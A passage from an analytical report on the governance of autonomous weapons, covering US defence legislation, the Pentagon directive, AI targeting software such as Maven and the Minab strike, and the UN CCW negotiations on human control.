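Under a strict reading, these rules go well beyond the directive and would make the imagined launcher hunter illegal, because nobody can supervise or stop a munition that has no radio link. A looser reading might accept a time limit set before launch as a way to end the engagement. The committee probably did not mean to ban all such weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft was meant to remove uncertainty, but without a definition of supervision it could create the same uncertainty again.

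The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons worked in realistic conditions, although that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Another provision would prohibit autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill.

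*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had passed only in committee. The House Armed Services Committee released a final text of 4,110 pages on 8 December. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Senate wanted to combine the bill with other legislation and that the two chambers appeared to be "on different paths".

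It is unclear what became of the provisions on human judgement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists no section on the subject under procurement or under research and testing, though it lists one on standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones. The provisions may appear in another part of the bill, but they were not yet law when the committee released the text.

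### A command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, describes it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that each service will also set up a component command.

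Plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command so far mostly concern equipment and organisation, although its name suggests special authority over autonomous attacks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. The planners want "acquisition and service-like authorities", broadly, powers to buy equipment and to organise and train forces. If Congress does not grant them, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

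None of this gives a person or a machine new permission to attack. Under the 2023 directive, the new commander, like any other combatant commander, would have to use weapons as senior officials had approved them. But the command could affect the division of authority indirectly. If it decides which drones to buy and how to train their operators, it will influence which modes the drones have and whether operators understand them.

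### Should targeting software count as a weapon?

The directive applies only to weapons. In *Defining Autonomy*, published in July 2026, CSIS argued that this limit leaves out the software that increasingly shapes the decision to strike.

Its argument starts from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system does rather than what it looks like. People still tend to apply that definition to the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. Modern command software can combine data from many sensors, assign targets, and determine when and what to strike. CSIS expects such software to do this soon without human approval, in which case it would be selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense.

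For example, suppose a program finds a missile launcher in satellite pictures, chooses it as a target and sends its coordinates to an ordinary guided missile, which launches automatically. The program has selected the launcher without the missile or a person making any choice. A careful reviewer might already class the whole arrangement as an autonomous weapon. CSIS would remove the doubt by extending the definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons.

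CSIS also cites NSPM-11 as support, which treats AI as a stack of layers and requires the AI itself to be controllable. CSIS's argument is reasonable, but the memorandum does not instruct the Pentagon to change the definition.

The proposal's scope is ambiguous. Its definition covers only software that can act without further human intervention, but CSIS also says the directive would apply to any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include software that ranks targets for people to approve.

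If ranking software came under the directive and people approved every strike, it would resemble a semi-autonomous weapon, which is already allowed to suggest and prioritise targets. It would need realistic testing, trained operators and data that staff could audit. It would not need senior review, which is normally required only for software that could order strikes by itself.

### One target every 86 seconds

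Palantir's Maven Smart System is a real example of such software. It analyses intelligence and helps people choose targets. The Pentagon made it a formal programme in March 2026, and CSIS describes it as effectively the backbone of plans to connect the forces of all the services.

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds.

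That is not how long a person had to judge each target, because many teams can work at once and can start before the attack. The table assumes 1,000 targets, divided equally among teams working around the clock.

| Number of teams | Time per target if all the work takes place in one day | Time per target if it takes place over a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
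| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes | 8 hours 24 minutes |

Given this average, one commander could not have carefully considered every target individually on the day. If a single person had to approve each one, they either did so very quickly or started earlier. But the figure is compatible with careful approval by many people, approval of targets in groups, and hurried approval of whatever the software proposed. It also does not show how many of the targets Maven suggested, since planners may have known about some fixed sites for years.

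Investigators would need to know who approved each target, when, and with what information. The number of rejected proposals would help too. If reviewers had accepted all 1,000 proposals, that would suggest they had little influence, unless someone had already removed the doubtful ones.

### The school at Minab

Out-of-date information may explain a missile strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that the strike killed 175 people, mostly young girls, while Newsweek reports that it killed about 120 children.

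O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, who argues that old information led Maven to target the school. The site was part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. Baker blames both the people who did not update a database and those who "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

If he is right about the database, more review time might not have been enough to save the children. A reviewer who spent an hour on the target but checked only the old record would still have seen a military site. A recent picture or a call to someone who knew the area might have revealed the school. This fits Douer and Meyer's conclusion that people contribute most when they have information the machine lacks.

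But the cause remains unsettled. Newsweek summarises press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Stale Imagery* report of September 2026. Public accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or a person had already put it on a target list. Nor do they show who approved the strike or what that person saw.

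The role of Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven reportedly used, is also uncertain. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but that a human makes the final decision.

If Baker's account is correct, the Minab strike supports the broader version of CSIS's proposal. Treating Maven as part of a weapon would have required its data sources to be open to audit, and an audit might have found the old record. The narrower definition would have made no difference if a person approved the strike. Neither version sets a limit on how long ago a target was last verified, though such a limit would address this kind of mistake more directly.

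### A smaller revision

Just Security proposes keeping the directive's basic definitions and clarifying how they apply. Its main example is the term "specific target group". Suppose reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade commander launches a swarm of drones to attack it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The question is whether the drones may search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

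At 30 km/h, a tank can travel 10 km in 20 minutes. By launch, the original tanks could therefore be anywhere in a circle of about 314 km², which grows while the drones fly and may contain other tanks. If the drones can recognise the original vehicles, they are still attacking what the commander selected, but if they attack any tank in the circle, the commander has in effect chosen a type of target, which the directive does not accept as a specific group.

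The current text answers this only in part. For missiles that lock on after launch, the military must use tactics that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets. The text does not specify how high that probability must be or when a selection expires. Just Security asks the Pentagon to settle such cases but does not propose a limit. One option would be to cancel the selection if the group breaks up before the weapon has locked on, unless an operator reconfirms it. That would prevent some of the brigade's attacks, especially under jamming.

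Just Security also argues that the directive should explain where AI agents belong. Scale AI, an American company, uses the term "agentic warfare" for systems that can plan, test and carry out multi-step actions. An agent that drafts a plan for a commander to approve has no authority to attack, but an agent that sends the orders itself, though it carries no explosive, may have as much authority as a drone that chooses its own target.

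Just Security is closer to CSIS on this point than its title suggests, since it accepts that autonomy may in future lie in a network of connected systems rather than in a single weapon. Explaining how the existing definition applies to such a network could achieve much of what CSIS wants, and would avoid covering every program whose output might eventually contribute to a strike.

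## The United Nations talks on limits to autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

A Group of Governmental Experts, open to all the parties, spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a draft. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, described this work at a preparatory meeting, which is recorded in an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The draft is known as the "rolling text" because he kept revising it. It is a set of elements that a future agreement might contain, not a treaty.

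### Which weapons the text covers

The 18 December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the description covers Harpy even though people load its library of radars.

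On 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks, the chair put two clarifications on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The second was that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a class of object and the system picks targets from it, the description covers the weapon.

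The second clarification closely matches the American directive, but the first is stricter. The Pentagon can class a drone as semi-autonomous because it intends the drone to attack only what an operator has selected. Under the first clarification, the drone would be covered if it were able to select targets without an operator. An Aegis ship whose crew approves every shot would probably be covered too, because its software could fire without their approval.

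As under the directive, a Ukrainian drone that can only follow the truck its pilot marked probably falls outside the description, but one that is allowed to look for another truck falls within it.

### What states would have to do at each phase

The December draft has requirements for a weapon's whole life. The table sorts the main ones by phase.

| Phase | Requirements in the December 2025 draft |
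|---|---|
| Design and testing | Review the weapon's legality, test it in realistic simulations, train its users, make its interface understandable, and reduce automation bias |
| Planning and launch | Have a person assess the legal obligations; limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks; keep the weapon within a defined perimeter |
| Search and attack | Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without a person; be able to deactivate it in time "and/or" build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself |
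| Assessment | Investigate and report possible violations, and hold individuals accountable |

An order that followed these rules might let a munition make one attack on a single model of missile launcher, within an area of 50 km² and a period of two hours. The limit on the number of attacks matters most for swarms. If a commander launches 40 such munitions, each can stay within its limit of one attack while the group carries out 40. The draft does not specify whether the limit applies to each weapon or to the whole operation.

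It also contains no figures, so commanders decide how strict the limits are, as they do under the American directive. The main check on their discretion is a separate prohibition on using a weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of armed conflict requires. That prohibition is worded firmly, but the detailed limits are only what states "should" ensure.

The draft does not require anyone to watch the weapon during an attack. Because the clause says "and/or", a munition with no radio link can comply by using a timer that disables it. An earlier CCW protocol takes a similar approach to anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must leave no more than one in 1,000 working after 120 days. These rules limit how long the mines remain dangerous, but nobody can stop an active mine from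 exploding under the wrong person.

### The final week of drafting

By the summer of 2026 most of the operational limits were in paragraph 36 of the draft. In a statement delivered on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep four of them: a responsible chain of command, operational limits, a rule that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also asked that the word "human" apply to both "judgment" and "control".

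Two days later the chair removed a paragraph about manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with the law. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but accepted the new draft as a basis for agreement.

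The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The chair called it a monumental result. Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also said the report understated the progress, but found it sufficient for starting negotiations.

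The report still calls for human involvement and specifies measures to achieve it. However, both the chair and the Turkish delegation referred to "control and human judgment", which suggests that "human" no longer applied to "control". A state could then argue that a geofence, software that keeps a weapon inside a boundary, provides the control and that a person provides the judgment at launch.

Before the adoption, Turkey, whose industry makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that it was joining the consensus on the understanding that the text does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. On its reading, a weapon may act autonomously within parameters a person has already authorised.

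### Three kinds of control

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, sorted the possible measures into three kinds. The measures in the rolling text fit these categories, though the text does not use them.

| Kind of control | Examples | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Over the weapon's settings | Types of target, time limit, boundary, self-destruction | Continues if the software and sensors work |
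| Over the environment | Use only where civilians are absent; fences, warnings and exclusion zones | Continues only while the place stays as people left it |
| Through human-machine interaction | Supervising, approving, vetoing, deactivating | Stops |

One kind of limit can partly replace another. A gun that guards a fenced test range needs less supervision than the same gun beside a road, because the fence keeps people away. But a setting on the weapon cannot replace knowledge of the environment. A boundary drawn on a map keeps a munition inside 50 km², but the munition operates the same way there even if a family has moved into a farmhouse.

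The experts argued over whether the first two kinds can be enough. According to Human Rights Watch (2025), the chair asked states whether people need "direct" control, or whether "indirect" control, including before the weapon selects a target, is sometimes enough. The organisation agreed that absolute human control is unnecessary, but found the questions hard to answer without clear definitions of both terms.

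The camps are therefore closer than their slogans make them seem. Few of them want a person to steer every missile, and Russia itself accepts that human control is important. The camps disagree about whether limits set in advance can ever be enough without someone who can step in, and about who decides.

### "Meaningful" or "context-appropriate"

Article 36, a British campaign group, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group meant it to exclude both a weapon with nobody in charge and one whose operator presses a button without knowing what the weapon will hit.

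According to a United Nations transcript, Australia told the experts that the phrase was vague and open to different interpretations, and so gave states little concrete guidance. Australia supported "context-appropriate" human control and judgement as a pragmatic compromise. In a joint statement to the CCW (2025), states that wanted negotiations noted a growing convergence around this wording.

Australia is right that "meaningful" needs explaining, but "context-appropriate" is no more precise. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere, whereas "context-appropriate" lets the amount of control vary, so a government could argue that very little is appropriate in some contexts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes calls from some observers to strengthen the concept by stating that people must always retain judgement and control.

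A modest minimum standard might require that someone understands the weapon, has recent information about where it will be used, and can either stop it or keep its mission so short that little will change. Phalanx could meet this standard in the open sea, but a Harpy searching a busy coast for nine hours could not.

### Two scales for deciding how much is enough

Researchers have tried to replace the adjectives with rules. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, proposed five levels of supervisory control. They resemble Sheridan's ten levels but concern only attacks.

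| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve | Unacceptable, because of automation bias |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
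| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey also asks that the person know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have enough time to think about whether the attack is necessary and appropriate, and be able to abort it quickly.

His rejection of level 3 is severe, since level 3 is ordinary consent mode. The experiments on automation bias and the Patriot shootdowns support his worry, but consent mode had advantages over veto mode in the 2002 drone experiment. The quality of a decision also depends on more than the level, because a person who receives one proposal with the evidence for and against it may well judge better than one who has to hurry through a list of 30 targets.

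Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher, build on Sharkey's levels but make the strictest control the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, and would have to justify each one by what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Relevant questions include whether it defends or attacks, whether it targets objects or people, whether civilians are likely to be nearby, and how long it runs alone.

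Applying both schemes to the same two weapons shows the difference. The first is a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on a warship in open water, with a crew member watching. The second is a Harpy without a data link, searching a large area for radars.

The gun is at level 4 on Sharkey's scale, but at close range its crew has no time to veto a shot. In practice it is therefore at level 5 and would be forbidden under the scale alone. Sharkey avoids this by treating weapons that react to incoming missiles and shells as a separate class, subject to conditions such as having a person monitor them who can shut them down. This exception does not cover Harpy, which is also at level 5.

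By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule would require a person to choose each of the gun's targets. The ship's captain could make a strong case for an exception because the gun defends a known point, its usual targets have nobody aboard, and waiting for approval could sink the ship. The exception would lapse if friendly aircraft were landing nearby, or if the crew used the gun against small boats with people in them.

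The case for an exception is weaker for Harpy. It attacks distinctive equipment, but it searches for hours where nobody is watching and cannot detect people nearby. Without an exception, an operator would have to select each radar, so Harpy would need a data link. If reconnaissance had found a single radar in an empty desert, Harpy's user might be granted a narrow exception for a short search.

The default rule works better for unfamiliar weapons because a manufacturer has to show why less control is safe. But somebody has to grant the exceptions. If each government grants its own, the rule may become as open to interpretation as the word "appropriate". If all 128 parties must agree, even sensible exceptions may never be granted.

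### Could a weapon built for lost link obey a duty to supervise?

If states added a rule that a person must be able to stop an autonomous weapon throughout an attack, a ship's gun could formally comply, because its supervisor is on board and doesn't need a radio link to stop it. The rule would also have to set a minimum time for the supervisor to intervene. Otherwise, a gun that gave a sailor two seconds to react would count as supervised.

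A strict version would prohibit any covered weapon from attacking after it lost contact. This would rule out a V2U without a modem, a Harpy without a data link, and a CAPTOR mine, since ordinary radio does not reach far under water. An army could comply by controlling drones through optical fibre, or by programming them to break off as soon as the signal failed. With the second option, any jammer could stop attacks in the area around it.

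*The Machines Aren't Waiting*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, highlights the software that let Ukrainian drones finish their attacks on Russian air bases despite jamming. Whether this breaks a duty to supervise depends on how long the rule allows supervision to be interrupted.

For example, a drone might fly at 25 metres per second towards a stationary target. If it loses contact, its software may continue for a fixed time, then must break off.

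| Longest gap allowed | Link fails 250 m away | Link fails 1 km away | Searching alone for two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Breaks off at once | Breaks off at once | Not allowed |
| 15 seconds | Hits after 10 seconds | Breaks off 625 m short | Not allowed |
| 60 seconds | Hits after 10 seconds | Hits after 40 seconds | Not allowed |

A gap of one minute would therefore permit most of the terminal guidance described in Ukraine but exclude weapons that search for targets for hours without an operator. Even with this limit, a targeted soldier could surrender in the last minute with no operator watching. Inspectors would struggle to verify the limit because it is set in software, which a soldier could change the day after an inspection.

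So a duty to supervise is compatible with some weapons built to keep operating when they lose their communications link, provided a person has already selected the target and the link is lost only briefly. The duty cannot be met with a weapon designed to find its own targets where no signal reaches, so the choice is between banning such weapons and relying on their settings and the environment in which they are used. The December draft takes the second approach.

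### The case for new law

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made the strongest proposals for change. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported the July draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for two additions.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not risk killing civilians or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread. Armed groups might acquire or modify them, and police forces might use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort.

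The second would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, but others become lawful targets only because of their use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops and then returns to carrying passengers. Software that learned in the morning to attack the bus could be wrong to do so by the afternoon.

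According to the ICRC, earlier drafts contained this restriction. The December text has the looser phrase "military objects", which adds little unless it means objects that are military by nature, since the law already forbids attacks on civilian objects. The narrower rule would exclude many military targets in a war like Ukraine's, where soldiers often travel in ordinary cars and vans. The best argument for the rule is that civilians travel in the same vehicles.

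Treaty supporters also want legal clarity. Austria warned the preparatory meeting of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" and argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the open questions. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that most governments at the November conference thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

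Support has grown, although the published counts measure different things. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring team of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft rose from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. During the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Being open to negotiation commits a government to very little, so 98 is an upper estimate of firm support.

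### Why the United States and Russia object

The United States prefers voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. It has argued since the early years of the talks that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more humane. In a 2018 paper to the experts, its delegation cited munitions that disable themselves, better information about civilians, and more accurate guidance. A treaty that required constant supervision could also outlaw weapons that the Pentagon's directive permits with senior approval.

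This argument is partly persuasive. A shell that disables itself is safer than one that stays live in a field for decades, and a general ban on autonomy could forbid that improvement. But the argument applies only to particular functions, so it gives little reason to oppose a ban on weapons that search for and attack people, or a time limit on unsupervised searches.

Russia told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide on the form and methods of that control. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does.

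The first point is correct, and the experts' text affirms it. A commander who sends a drone against a market is breaking the law whatever software the drone carries. Russia's second point creates a difficulty. If each state chooses its own form of control, a government can treat a list of targets loaded before take-off as sufficient, and nobody can show that it has broken a common standard. Russia also has a practical reason to keep this freedom, since it probably already uses drones that choose their own targets.

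The draft only partly answers Russia. Because it sets no maximum time, area or number of attacks, states would still decide most of these matters for themselves even if it became binding. A treaty would constrain them much more if it included the ICRC's two additions or set numerical limits.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what would follow the experts' report. They started from a proposal by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted 25 days and a draft treaty in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

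Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and much of the bargaining took place in private. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reconstructs how the central sentence changed. He supports a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him.

| When | What the proposal called for |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", to be completed by 2028 |
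| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

A protocol would have been a binding addition to the CCW. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation is said to have lacked instructions from Moscow allowing it to accept any negotiations.

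The final document gives the Group of Governmental Experts a mandate for 2027 and 2028. The experts will draft the instrument and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can block either result.

The change of verb may matter less than it first seemed, because the Geneva mandate leaves the legal form open. Opponents can spend two years discussing the content and still refuse to be bound by it. By contrast, the committee that the UN General Assembly set up in 2019, at Russia's urging, had a mandate to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it produced a binding treaty five years later.

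Switzerland, which presided over the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward" and noted that the consensus rule had made a treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair, because the experts have moved from listing elements to drafting an instrument, but the states most able to build these weapons have accepted no new limit on them.

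Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997, when supporters of a ban, frustrated by the CCW, negotiated one without the United States, Russia or China, and again for cluster munitions in 2008. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, because no opponent could veto it. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined. Some members might also leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine treaty in response to the threat from Russia.
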